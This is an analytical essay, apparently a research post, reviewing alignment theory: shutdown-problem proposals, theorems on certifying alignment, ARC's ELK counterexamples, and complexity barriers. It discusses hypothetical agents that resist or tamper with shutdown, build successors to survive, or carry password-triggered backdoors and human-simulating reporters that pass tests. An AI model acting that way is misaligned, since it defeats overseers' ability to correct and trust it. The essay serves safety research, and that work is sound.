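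The argument needs two further premises. The first is that the agent won't sacrifice anything to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them, which Thornley expects of any competent agent. The second is that resisting shutdown requires some sacrifice. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, because an agent can't use the same effort both to resist and to make paperclips. If both premises hold, developers can shut down an agent even if they gave it the wrong goal.

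*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, using a game in which an AI assistant can block or cause its own shutdown.

### Objections to the proposal

An agent that ignores the odds of shutdown will take risks that its user wouldn't want. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. If it is still running afterwards, it will earn another $100. The chance of that is 99% after honest work and 1% after theft, so honest work earns the user $100 on average and theft earns $3. But theft pays a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent steals. Thornley accepts this drawback and replies that developers can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law.

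Critics also doubt that incomplete preferences would last. An agent with them can fall for a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free, and it might complete its preferences to protect itself. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such agents play strictly dominated strategies, meaning that another strategy would always have done better. Sami Petersen disputes this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it. If the plan were to keep the button unpressed, that could bring back the original problem, so his solution still depends on the claim that every real option mixes early and late shutdowns.

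Even then, the comparison doesn't always favour allowing shutdown. Suppose surviving an attempt to resist would show the agent that it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips afterwards. Resisting would then give it 0 paperclips if shutdown came early and 10 if it came late, while allowing shutdown would give it 1 and 3. Neither action is better in both cases, so the agent may resist. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly trying would be stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a token effort. In his example, that effort raises its chance of surviving from 10% to 10.01%.

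The agent might also act through other machines. A commenter on *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, an earlier version of the proposal, objected that a paperclip-making agent would build a successor, and doubted that developers could train in such preferences. Thornley replies that the easiest successor to build is a copy, which would have the same preferences. The agent would probably have to train any other kind of successor, and would then face an alignment problem of its own. He concedes that an agent might build a robot in advance to resist shutdown if it later received good news, but expects the resources needed to build the robot to deter the agent.

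Some evidence on training comes from an experiment that Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Cullen and colleagues used Thornley's method to train agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to vary the length of their lives almost perfectly, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for whatever length they chose.

Thorstad thinks neutral agents give up too much. In his example, an agent has two moves, or five if it presses a button that extends the game. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins. A neutral agent presses it only about half the time, even if the extra moves are worth a thousand coins. It still gets the maximum usefulness score, because Cullen and colleagues compare its performance with the best possible for each game length. They acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary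 sense. The loss is hard to avoid, because an agent that valued extra time enough to press this button would also have a reason to resist shutdown.

### Do the shutdown premises fit real agents?

Thorstad also questions whether developers need to accept that tradeoff. He focuses on the condition that an agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. In Thornley's first theorem, nobody has asked the agent to stop. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may ask it to shut down, and argues that a request changes two things.

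Whether an agent prefers to shut down can depend on what it believes and on what its actions mean. If people urgently ask it to stop, it has evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and it may prefer to shut down for that reason. An agent that cares at all about people's wishes also won't be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, even if everything else turns out the same. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something foul but drops it when asked.

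Thornley had already considered training agents to dislike tampering and concluded that nobody could be confident of the result. Agents could tamper in too many ways, including with decoy buttons, threats and misleading arguments, and they might tamper despite the dislike when enough was at stake. Thorstad replies that developers need to train this specific dislike only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after people have begged it to stop. An agent can be far from perfectly obedient without being that indifferent to people.

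Thorstad and Thornley don't dispute the proof, but they disagree about what training produces, which the theorem can't settle. Given the theorem, Thorstad has to defend the claim that agents will care enough about requests, and Thornley has to defend the claim that developers can't count on that.

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who built on work by Alex Turner and others. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads it to behave perfectly in training. When the agent then faces a situation it never met in training, every reward function that favours shutting down has a counterpart that fits the training just as well but swaps the reward for shutting down with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, the swapped function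 makes it avoid shutdown. With nine such states, the chance that it shuts down is at most about one in ten on these assumptions.

The assumption of equal likelihood means that training has no inductive bias outside the situations it covers. Thorstad points out that models don't learn this way. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, but the theorem's argument would make theft at least as likely as leaving it alone. The theorem is valid, but its premise excludes the generalisation that developers rely on.

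### Checking whether a system is aligned

Some theorems set a minimum on the resources that alignment requires. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement and gives lower bounds that grow with the number of objectives, agents and states. Such bounds apply to any method that needs the agreement, but developers can lower them by seeking agreement on fewer objectives.

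Other theorems concern how developers could tell that a system is aligned. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers procedures that examine a system and return a verdict of "aligned" or "unaligned". Developers would like such a procedure to have three properties:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness:** it certifies every aligned system, and its certificate covers every possible input.
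- **Tractability:** its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal argues that no procedure can have all three. A sound and complete procedure has to settle a question about every possible input. For ordinary neural networks, that question is NP-hard, so no fast method exists for all cases unless P = NP, which most experts believe is false. For systems that can run any program, no method exists even with unlimited time. This follows from Rice's theorem, which applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. The theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

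A sound and fast procedure has time to try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, so its threshold must be 0.05 or lower. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those two numbers. A procedure that tries no inputs in that interval can't tell the systems apart, so it has to reject both to be safe.

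Agarwal turns this into a bound. With *n* test inputs, some gap between them is at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide. If the line between aligned and misaligned thresholds falls in the middle of that gap, a sound checker must reject every aligned system in half of it:

thresholds wrongly rejected ≥ 1 / (2(*n* + 1))

With nine evenly spaced tests, that is 0.05, which means every aligned system in the example. With 999 tests it is 0.0005.

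The bound assumes the line falls in the worst place for the checker. A checker who knows the line is at 0.05 can do far better. One test at 0.05 gives 1 for the system with a threshold of 0.04 and 0 for the system with 0.06, and leaves only a threshold of exactly 0.05 in doubt. A checker who can read the system's parameters doesn't need any tests, because the threshold is one of them. Agarwal's argument about finite testing applies only to checkers who feed inputs to a system and observe its outputs. Large networks don't have a single number that gives the answer, so a checker who reads their weights still faces the NP-hardness result.

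A procedure can have any two of the properties:

| Properties kept | Property given up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Tractability | Solvers that check every case for a small network and a simple requirement |
| Sound and tractable | Completeness | Tools that prove a requirement for a limited range of inputs |
| Complete and tractable | Soundness | Passing every system that scores well on a stand-in for alignment, such as a reward model |

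The last row covers most current practice, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The stand-in may differ from what people want, so a system can pass and still be misaligned. A procedure that certified every system would also be complete and tractable, so these two properties alone provide little assurance.

Agarwal notes that the result doesn't apply if developers define alignment as passing a fixed set of tests. Agarwal also excludes today's deployed language models from the stronger claim, that no method exists even with unlimited time, because these models have finite memory and precision. For them, the obstacle is the time a check might take.

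### Any program and a chosen program

Undecidability results mean that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is safe. They don't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, though they are often quoted as if they did. Similarly, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop, but anyone can see that a program that counts to ten and quits will stop. A developer needs only one useful system with a proof that it is safe, and can choose the system with that proof in mind.

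The same reply applies to NP-hardness, which concerns the worst cases. A developer can train many networks, run a fast, sound checker on all of them, and deploy only one that passes. The checker will reject some aligned networks, but that matters only if it rejects all the useful ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept a similar loss in their debate protocol.

The theorems leave open whether any highly capable network would pass. Agarwal's experiment shows how quickly a fast checker can fail as the region it checks grows. The experiment used a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to keep its output at 0.5 or more across a square of inputs. The checker computed a guaranteed minimum output over larger and larger parts of the square. It certified parts covering up to 49% of the area and failed on those covering 64% or more. For the whole square, it could guarantee only an output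 of at least 0.0002.

The trained network was correct on 95% of a grid of test points, so it may have broken the requirement in places. If it did, the checker was right to withhold a certificate for the whole square, so this result doesn't cleanly measure how many safe systems the checker rejects. A slower solver could probably have determined whether such a small network met the requirement. But frontier models are vastly larger, and nobody can yet write "does what people intend" as a condition on numbers.

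### Certainty and high confidence

A proof that certainty is impossible doesn't rule out high confidence. Suppose developers test a system on 3,000 randomly chosen inputs and it never fails. If its failure rate were one in 1,000, it would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The developers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, and more tests without a failure would lower that bound. This procedure isn't sound in Agarwal's sense, because it will occasionally pass a bad system, but engineers routinely accept such risks.

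The calculation assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use, and that testers recognise failures. Alignment researchers worry that either assumption could fail. A network that misbehaves only when it receives a secret password would pass the 3,000 tests, and so would a human simulator if the people marking the answers made the mistakes it imitates. Agarwal notes that developers have no true measure of alignment against which to calibrate their error rate. So developers can in principle be confident in a system, but they need some reason beyond a clean test record.

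Agarwal therefore wants every safety claim to state which of the three properties it gives up, what its guarantee covers and what it doesn't. This is like Thornley's rule for shutdown, and it is the best reply to people who find such theorems too abstract to use. But breaking a premise isn't enough, because developers can escape Agarwal's theorem by defining alignment as passing a fixed set of tests, which makes their systems no safer. They also have to ask Thornley's further question, whether breaking the premise would help.

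### A test case: *The Alignment Trap*

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes much stronger claims. It argues that alignment by machine learning is a logical contradiction, because developers use machine learning when they can't list all the rules for a task, but would need that list to produce enough examples of safe behaviour. It then argues for five "pillars of impossibility", which are that safe systems are impossible to find, check, learn or store, and that training for ability works against safety.

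Yao's opening argument assumes that a model learns a rule only from examples that cover it comprehensively. If that were true, machine learning would fail at other tasks too, such as learning English, whose rules nobody can list. Models do generalise beyond their examples. Whether they generalise as people intend is a serious question, but the argument doesn't address it.

The core of the result about checking is sound. Yao builds a system that acts safely on an input exactly when a logical formula is true for that input. Checking that the system is perfectly safe therefore means deciding whether the formula is true for every input, which is a famously hard problem. Like Agarwal's theorem, this result concerns arbitrary systems, including ones built to be hard to check.

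Yao claims that the difficulty persists when people will tolerate a few errors, but the proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ for inputs of *m* bits. Yao argues that society will demand an error rate of no more than one in a billion from powerful systems. The proof doesn't cover that tolerance for inputs of 30 bits or more, because 2⁻³⁰ is slightly less than one in a billion. A prompt of 100 ordinary characters takes about 800 bits, for which the limit is around 10⁻²⁴¹. Yao states that the difficulty persists at a tolerance of one in a billion for any sufficiently complex system, but the limit falls further below that tolerance as inputs get longer. On the same assumptions as before, about three billion random tests with no errors would give 95% confidence that a system meets the tolerance.

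Yao defends the focus on worst cases by pointing out that a capable system searches for whatever serves its goal rather than meeting inputs at random, so it may find the rare case that testers missed. This is a good objection to relying on random tests, and the SmartVault's search for plans that look good shows the same danger. Yao's argument supports caution about average failure rates, but it doesn't extend the proof to tolerances the proof leaves out.

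Another argument is based on the number of possible systems. Four-bit inputs can take 16 values, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible systems that answer yes or no to each input. Yao assumes that exactly one of these is safe, but most tasks allow many acceptable answers. If only one input were dangerous, and only one answer to it were harmful, half of the systems would be safe. Even if safe systems are rare, training doesn't pick systems at random. For example, only one of the 65,536 systems answers all 16 questions of a yes-or-no arithmetic test correctly, and developers can train a network to do that.

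The claim that safe systems are impossible to find depends on a proof that they take up no volume in the space of possible weights. Yao gives each network a safety margin and argues that a small change to the weights of any safe network can push its margin below the required level. But the proof also assumes that the margin varies continuously with the weights. If the required margin is 0.1 and a network has a margin of 0.3, then all sufficiently small changes to its weights leave the margin above 0.1. The networks immediately around it are therefore also safe, so safe networks do take up some volume. A later theorem, that training almost never reaches a safe network, doesn't fix this problem because it takes as an axiom that the safe set is thin. Yao reports that a computer check of the core theorems is in progress. The check could expose a gap like this one, but it couldn't show that the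 axioms describe real networks.

Yao's experiment also suggests that safe systems are rare but not infinitely rare. Of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random, without any training, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the paper's safety threshold of 1%.

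## Is ruling out families what makes elimination cumulative?

Only about one in 270 of Yao's random policies was safe. If good alignment proposals are also rare, researchers who discard bad ones one at a time may never reach a good one. Elimination is cumulative when each result leaves less for later researchers to check. This requires counterexamples that apply to proposals nobody has made yet, and researchers who know about and use those counterexamples.

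### Counting designs

Suppose an alignment proposal consists of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developers train only on human labels, whether the training signal depends on the network's activations, and whether the developers judge the network from its finished weights. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible proposals.

A counterexample to one design leaves 1,048,575 others. A breaker who defeated one design every day would need about 2,870 years to defeat them all. But a counterexample that defeats every design with a particular answer to one question removes 524,288 designs at once. Ten such results, each about a different question, leave 1,024 designs, and 20 leave one.

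Many family-level arguments need more than one premise. The complexity penalty, for example, fails only if the predictor is large as well. In general, an argument that depends on *k* of the 20 answers removes 2²⁰⁻ᵏ designs:

| Answers the argument depends on | Designs removed | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (one complete design) | 1 | About one in a million |
| 10 | 1,024 | One in 1,024 |
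| 3 | 131,072 | One in eight |
| 1 | 524,288 | Half |

The share of designs an argument removes depends only on *k*, its number of premises. An argument with one premise removes half the designs whether there are 20 questions or 200, so a breaker who can find such arguments needn't worry about how many designs there are. Christiano and colleagues make a related claim that if anything can meet their worst-case standard, aiming for it greatly narrows the search.

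### What the count leaves out

Nobody has written down the 20 questions. Benson-Tilsen tells newcomers that they can't even read up on what the *problems* in alignment are, because there's "no list" of them.

The count also assumes that developers can answer each question independently. In the comments under *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, one reader doubts that anyone has split alignment into even two subproblems that people can work on separately. Demski says the field has established subproblems, such as reward hacking, but no specific plan for fitting them together. If the answer to one question restricts the answers to others, ruling out one answer might remove far more than half the workable designs, or almost none.

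Families can also overlap. Two arguments about different questions each remove half the list, but together they remove three quarters, because 262,144 designs are ruled out by both. Sometimes one family lies entirely inside another. For example, the ELK report's argument against using labellers with AI assistants covers a subset of the methods that train only on labels. Once someone has shown that no method in the larger family comes with a guarantee, the argument against the smaller one removes nothing more from the list, though it explains what well-informed labellers might still miss.

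New ideas make the list longer. Cryptographic scrambling seemed to exclude every design that judges a network from its finished weights. These designs made up half of the list. ARC then proposed recording how the weights develop during training, which adds a 21st question and doubles the list to 2,097,152 designs. The scrambling argument applies only to designs that keep no such record, so it still removes 524,288 designs, but they are now a quarter of the list.

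Developers also don't choose designs at random. If most of them are drawn to the same few ideas, a narrow counterexample to one of those ideas may save more work than a broad one that rules out half a million designs nobody would have tried.

The most serious problem is that an exclusion might remove the good designs. Suppose ten of the 1,048,576 designs would work in practice, and eight of those belong to a family that a breaker rejects because it *could* fail. The rejection halves the list to 524,288 designs but leaves only two that work, so a developer who picks at random has a one in 262,144 chance of getting a working design, down from about one in 105,000. This example illustrates Turner's complaint about the worst-case standard. The reply is that a developer who needs a guarantee wouldn't have counted those eight designs as good.

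### Two imaginary worlds

Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has the longest record of ruling out families of approaches, and alignment researchers sometimes compare their work with it. One has cited a complexity result as a formal reason to look inside a system instead of treating it as a black box. Christiano has suggested that solving alignment in the worst case could be as hard as P versus NP, the field's central open problem.

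P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in his blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Checking a proposed group means checking only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

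Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, but nobody had proved it when Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026. The claim that they differ is a family-level claim of the weaker form, that for every fast algorithm there is an input on which it fails. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow illustrates how much this covers with a silly algorithm of Gasarch's. It turns the network of friends into a table of numbers, calculates the table's eigenvalues, and looks for two that are in prime positions in the list and differ by more than a set amount. The algorithm doesn't work, but a proof that P and NP differ has to rule it out along with infinitely many others.

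A reader replied that one famous proof excludes infinitely many programs in a few lines. Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If you had such a predictor, you could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, so the predictor would be wrong about that program. This technique is called diagonalization.

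Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 that arguments of this kind can't settle P versus NP by themselves. They imagined giving every computer an oracle, a device that answers questions of some chosen kind in a single step. A diagonal argument still works with an oracle. The diagonal program runs another program step by step and then gives the opposite answer, and if the other program consults the oracle, the diagonal program can consult it too. Theorists say a proof relativizes if it holds whatever oracle they add.

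In one of the two worlds that Baker, Gill and Solovay described, the oracle is so powerful that programs can use it to find solutions as easily as they can check them, so P equals NP.

In the other world, there is a hidden list of strings of 0s and 1s, and the oracle reveals only whether a given string is on it. The problem is to decide whether the list contains any string of length *n*. This problem is in NP because, if somebody names a string, you can check it with one query. Finding one is much harder, since there are 1,048,576 strings of length 20 and a program limited to 20³ steps can check at most 8,000 of them. The oracle's designer answers "no" to every query the program makes. If the program then answers that the list contains a string of that length, the designer leaves the list empty at that length, and if it answers that there is none, the designer adds a string it never checked,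 so the program is wrong either way. By doing this to every fast program, each at a different length, the designer makes a world in which P and NP differ.

A relativizing proof that P and NP differ would also hold in the first world, where they are equal, and a relativizing proof that they are equal would hold in the second, where they differ. So there can't be a relativizing proof of either, a result theorists call the relativization barrier. Each world is a family-level counterexample of the stronger form, because it rules out every relativizing proof of one of the two answers. The oracles don't need to exist, just as ARC's breaker doesn't need a real predictor that runs on one enormous Bayes net.

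### Getting past the barrier

Theorists learned from the barrier that a successful proof would have to use some fact about computation that stops being true when every machine has an oracle.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that a weak computer can check the answer to any problem solvable with a modest amount of memory by questioning a powerful but untrusted computer. The proof rewrites logical formulas as ordinary algebra, so "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. The weak computer can then put in numbers other than 0 and 1 and catch false answers it would otherwise miss. An oracle answers only yes-or-no questions about strings and has no formula to rewrite, so the proof doesn't carry over to every oracle world.

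In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson found a barrier to this escape route. They gave the oracles an algebraic form as well, and showed that proofs that also hold with these stronger oracles can't settle P versus NP.

Other researchers had moved to circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. In the 1980s they proved that several restricted kinds of circuit need an enormous number of gates to compute certain functions. In 1994, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found that most of these proofs worked in the same way. Each proof identifies a property that a good share of all functions have, but that no function with a small circuit has. The property can also be checked fairly quickly from a complete table of a function's values. Razborov and Rudich called such proofs natural.

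Natural proofs conflict with cryptography. Cryptographers believe that some functions with small circuits look random to anyone with realistic computing power. Suppose a natural proof uses a property that half of all functions have and no function with a small circuit has. Someone could then test ten tables to see whether they came from random functions or from small circuits. Ten random functions would all lack the property only once in 1,024 tries, so if all ten lack it, they almost certainly came from small circuits. A natural proof powerful enough to separate P from NP would therefore distinguish the cryptographers' functions from random ones, and if the cryptographers are right, no such proof exists.

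The natural proofs barrier came from comparing proofs that had worked, whereas alignment researchers usually generalise from proposals that have failed. The barrier also depends on an unproven assumption. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in 2026. That doesn't refute the assumption behind the natural proofs barrier, but that assumption could also turn out to be false, and the barrier would then no longer hold.

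The two barriers have the same parts as the best-known counterexample in alignment:

| | Relativization | Natural proofs | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the family shares | Its arguments hold with any oracle | It relies on a common property that is easy to test | Its training signal depends only on answers and human labels |
| What defeats it | Two imaginary oracles | Functions that look random but have small circuits | A reporter that imitates whoever supplies the labels |
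| What remains uncertain | Nothing | Whether such functions exist | Whether training finds that reporter |
| Where researchers turned | Algebra and circuits | Proofs about specially built functions | The network's internals |

### Did the barriers guide the 2026 proofs?

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different. The question is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, and theorists had considered it a warm-up for that problem since the late 1970s. If barriers save researchers time, work on this question is a good place to look for the effect.

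The problem concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers. If the rows of a 2-by-2 grid are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 grid, each has about 2.4 quintillion terms when written out in full. There is a method that finds the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody knows a comparably fast one for the permanent. VP and VNP differ if no such method exists that uses only addition and multiplication.

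Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* grid takes at least roughly 2 to the power (log *n*)^(4/3) operations. Since *n*ᵏ equals 2 to the power *k* × log *n*, with logarithms to base 2, the bound exceeds *n*ᵏ once log *n* exceeds *k*³, leaving constants aside. It passes *n*² when *n* is above 256 and eventually passes every other fixed power. The bound is still far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps that the best known method takes.

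Fortnow describes the argument in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). It splits the problem into two cases, handling one with an argument about matrix rank and the other by diagonalization. It uses essentially no algebraic geometry, the main tool of Geometric Complexity Theory, Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni's programme to separate the permanent from the determinant. Supporters valued the programme partly because it seemed able to avoid the known barriers.

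Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, suggests that both proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier by using diagonalization. That makes sense, because a diagonal argument builds one function to disagree with particular circuits and doesn't need a property that many functions share. He expects there is also an explanation for how the proofs avoid an algebraic version of the relativization barrier, but he couldn't yet give one.

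This is an explanation after the fact. It doesn't show that anyone, human or AI, chose diagonalization because of the barriers, and neither Fortnow nor Aaronson reports that the barriers guided the search. If the barriers had guided it, you might expect someone to be able to explain right away how the proofs got past both.

The proofs also show how easily people can read too much into a barrier. Relativization excludes proofs that use *only* simulation, diagonalization and other methods that survive the addition of an oracle. Someone who remembered this as "diagonalization doesn't work" would have discarded half of the successful argument. In the counting example, the same mistake would be to exclude one setting of a choice when only one combination of settings has been ruled out.

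Success hasn't carried over to the main problem either. Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers, and Computational Complexity concludes that the proof offers no technique for handling the full power of computation. Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ had dropped from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, and the new proofs raised it to 96%. Fortnow still sees no good approach to the problem, half a century after Baker, Gill and Solovay's result. Theorists have learned from barriers why certain proofs can't work, and that knowledge has lasted, but they haven't learned from it which proof will work.

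### What alignment researchers have reused

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) counterexamples have also applied to later proposals. When ARC judged its contest, it could sort about nine-tenths of the 197 entries by the counterexamples they faced, some of which it had published before the contest opened. For example, entries that rewarded varied answers faced a counterexample that ARC had already listed. Other entries gave the reporter a random selection of activations, and the judges expected more sophisticated selection methods to face the same counterexamples.

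The results also combine, because they apply to different families. The human simulator removes the worst-case guarantee from methods that use only answers and labels, and scrambling removes it from methods that look inside a network but see only the finished weights. A developer who accepts both arguments and still wants that guarantee needs something else, such as information about how the network was trained. ARC's work has followed the same order. Its 2021 report began with training on people's answers and ended with penalties that depend on a reporter's computation. Later ARC looked for the reasons behind a network's predictions, and it now plans to watch training. It gives scrambling as the reason for that last step.

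The best evidence for accumulation in ARC's own work is that two eliminations left fewer approaches to consider, and researchers then pursued those. But this change of agenda shows only that the counterexamples influenced what ARC does. ARC would have made the same change if the counterexamples were misleading and the abandoned methods would have worked.

Research on debate has a more complete record. Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in 2020 and made an exception for robust arguments. Later theorists turned that exception into a condition they could prove theorems about. Three other researchers then found an error in the theorists' work, corrected it and helped to simplify the protocol. People outside the original group built on a negative result, and each step left a proof that the next group could check.

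### Signs that the results don't add up

The contest also produced contrary evidence. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported that most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much the entrants would converge. Some entries did contain new ideas or counterexamples, but if the aim was to find more of these, much of the effort repeated ARC's earlier work.

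A more encouraging interpretation of convergence is that the two groups have found most of the approaches people can readily think of. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. To use invented figures, suppose ARC had thought of 20 distinct approaches and the entrants thought of 15, including 12 of ARC's. ARC's approaches would then make up 80% of the entrants' approaches. If they also made up 80% of all the approaches people could readily think of, there would be 25 in total, and the two groups would have found 23 of them.

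That estimate assumes that the two searches were independent, but they weren't. The entrants were responding to ARC's report, with its vault, its reporters and its list of failed ideas, so they looked in the same places. Convergence could mean that few approaches remain or that everybody started from the same report. Even an accurate estimate would cover only the ideas that people found easy to think of in 2022.

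Benson-Tilsen is more pessimistic about the field. He says that few people study the important questions, and that when they share what they have learned, "other people do not build on that." The work on debate is a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim. He advises newcomers to study what others have learned, but also to defer to them as little as possible and to break five or ten times as many proposals as they otherwise would. People who follow this advice will rediscover many known failures.

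Some of that repetition is useful, since a counterexample that many people have worked through themselves is less likely to contain a hidden mistake. The repetition also takes less time when a counterexample covers a whole family. A newcomer can work through the human simulator argument in an afternoon and then apply it to any labelling scheme, whereas a file of a thousand separate failures would take years to check and might not include the scheme in question.

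When Christiano and colleagues began work on the ELK report, they thought the core of the problem was to find any training objective that favors the direct translator over the human simulator. By the time they published, several of their techniques seemed able to do this in the simplest cases. They were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty, and thought there might be only "a slew of technical difficulties with particular approaches." If there was a fundamental difficulty, they didn't think anyone had produced a counterexample that captured it cleanly.

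On that view, the counterexamples had removed many designs without explaining why the remaining ones might fail. The report gave a different reason for optimism, that partly successful methods might work together. For example, a penalty on computation might force a bad reporter to do something like direct translation internally. Developers might then be able to extract the translation with imitative generalisation, in which people adopt the best model that a search can find. This approach accumulated a set of tools, and each counterexample showed the limits of one of them.

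### ARC's forecasts

The report's forecasts also give some idea of how much progress its authors expected from this way of working. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving ELK or understand much better what makes it difficult. Christiano personally estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change their picture.

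ARC did turn to a new approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether a network's output looks good for the normal reason. Somebody could call that a qualitative change of picture, but it didn't solve ELK or explain why it is hard.

Nobody has still managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone produce serious evidence for it, according to ARC's 2026 account, which is one researcher's view. The researcher cannot say even roughly how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many colleagues remain optimistic. The account lists the idea as an optional part of the plan, but it would be valuable because a working detector would deal both with models that behave well only for show and with models that exploit flaws in their reward.

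Nobody has ruled out mechanistic anomaly detection. A breaker can attack particular detectors, and some have done badly in experiments, but the general idea is still too vague for a counterexample to contradict. The counting argument doesn't account for a proposal like this, which nobody can eliminate or show to survive. It may stay on the list for years without anyone learning much about it.

The forecasts are hard to score. If the change of direction doesn't count as major progress, Christiano's 25% was reasonable, because he thought major progress was less likely than not. The broader hope for significant progress by the end of 2022 looks too optimistic. The 50% estimate is still open, since nobody has solved worst-case ELK or shown that it can't be solved.

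Five years without an answer needn't move that estimate much. Let *q* be the chance that researchers would have found a solution by now if there is one, and *r* the chance that they would have found a convincing reason for giving up if there isn't. Starting from 50%, the chance that the problem is solvable becomes:

(1 − *q*) / [(1 − *q*) + (1 − *r*)]

If *q* and *r* are equal, the result is still 50%. If *q* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.2, it falls to about 38%. Impossibility is often harder to establish than success, so a modest drop seems reasonable. But ARC didn't spend all five years on the original problem, which makes both *q* and *r* smaller and the silence less informative.

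### Failures that accumulate one at a time

Demski likes counterexamples that apply to many proposals, but he doesn't think narrower ones are wasted. In a footnote to *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he calls eliminating a doomed plan one version at a time "a fine type of progress, even if slow." If the plan isn't doomed, the breaker finds the small faults that the builder needs to fix.

Ruling out designs one at a time is feasible because developers will never consider a million of them. If a company is choosing among a dozen serious candidates, someone can examine each one. Narrow results are also safer, because a mistaken objection to a family can turn people away from half the list instead of a single design.

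Broad lessons also often come from narrow failures. In the ELK report, the builder kept improving the labeller, and the breaker kept describing a reporter that imitated the improved labeller. Stating the shared premise at the start could have avoided some of those rounds. But the rounds showed that improving the labeller left the premise untouched, and the last one revealed the problem of matching human concepts to alien ones. Razborov and Rudich also needed a collection of separate proofs before they could see what the proofs had in common.

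A single failure can also help researchers improve a method without excluding anything else. ARC hopes to build this into its estimators, which predict a network's average behaviour from its structure. Its hope rests on what it calls the No-Coincidence Principle, which holds that if something happens that was very unlikely according to a sensible rough calculation, there is a structural reason. For example, a rough calculation predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. If there turned out to be finitely many, then under the principle mathematicians could find out why. Similarly, when an estimator is badly wrong about a network, somebody should be able to identify the structure it missed and supply that as advice, so that each failure improves the next estimate.

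ARC is also adding positive results one at a time. It has divided its search for estimators into separate problems for different types of network, which it can give to academics in different fields, and it says it still learns something important from every new type. This work is cumulative and doesn't depend on ruling anything out. The difficulty is turning failures into advice, which ARC hasn't yet worked out how to do.

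Elimination can be cumulative even when it doesn't rule out whole families. Narrow failures accumulate when someone compares them, uses them to repair a method, or has only a few candidates to choose from. Family-level results have the advantage when new proposals keep arriving, because they can apply to a proposal as soon as someone makes it.

### A unified account of failure

Christiano has said that if no proposal survives, he would combine his failure stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible, which he calls a second victory condition. The account would describe a simple situation in which misalignment seems inevitable and explain why. It would do for alignment something like what the relativization barrier did for proofs, but on a larger scale.

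His optimism comes partly from theoretical computer science, where he thinks people surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand clearly why they can't. Even when they do neither, as with P versus NP, they may learn why the obvious arguments fail.

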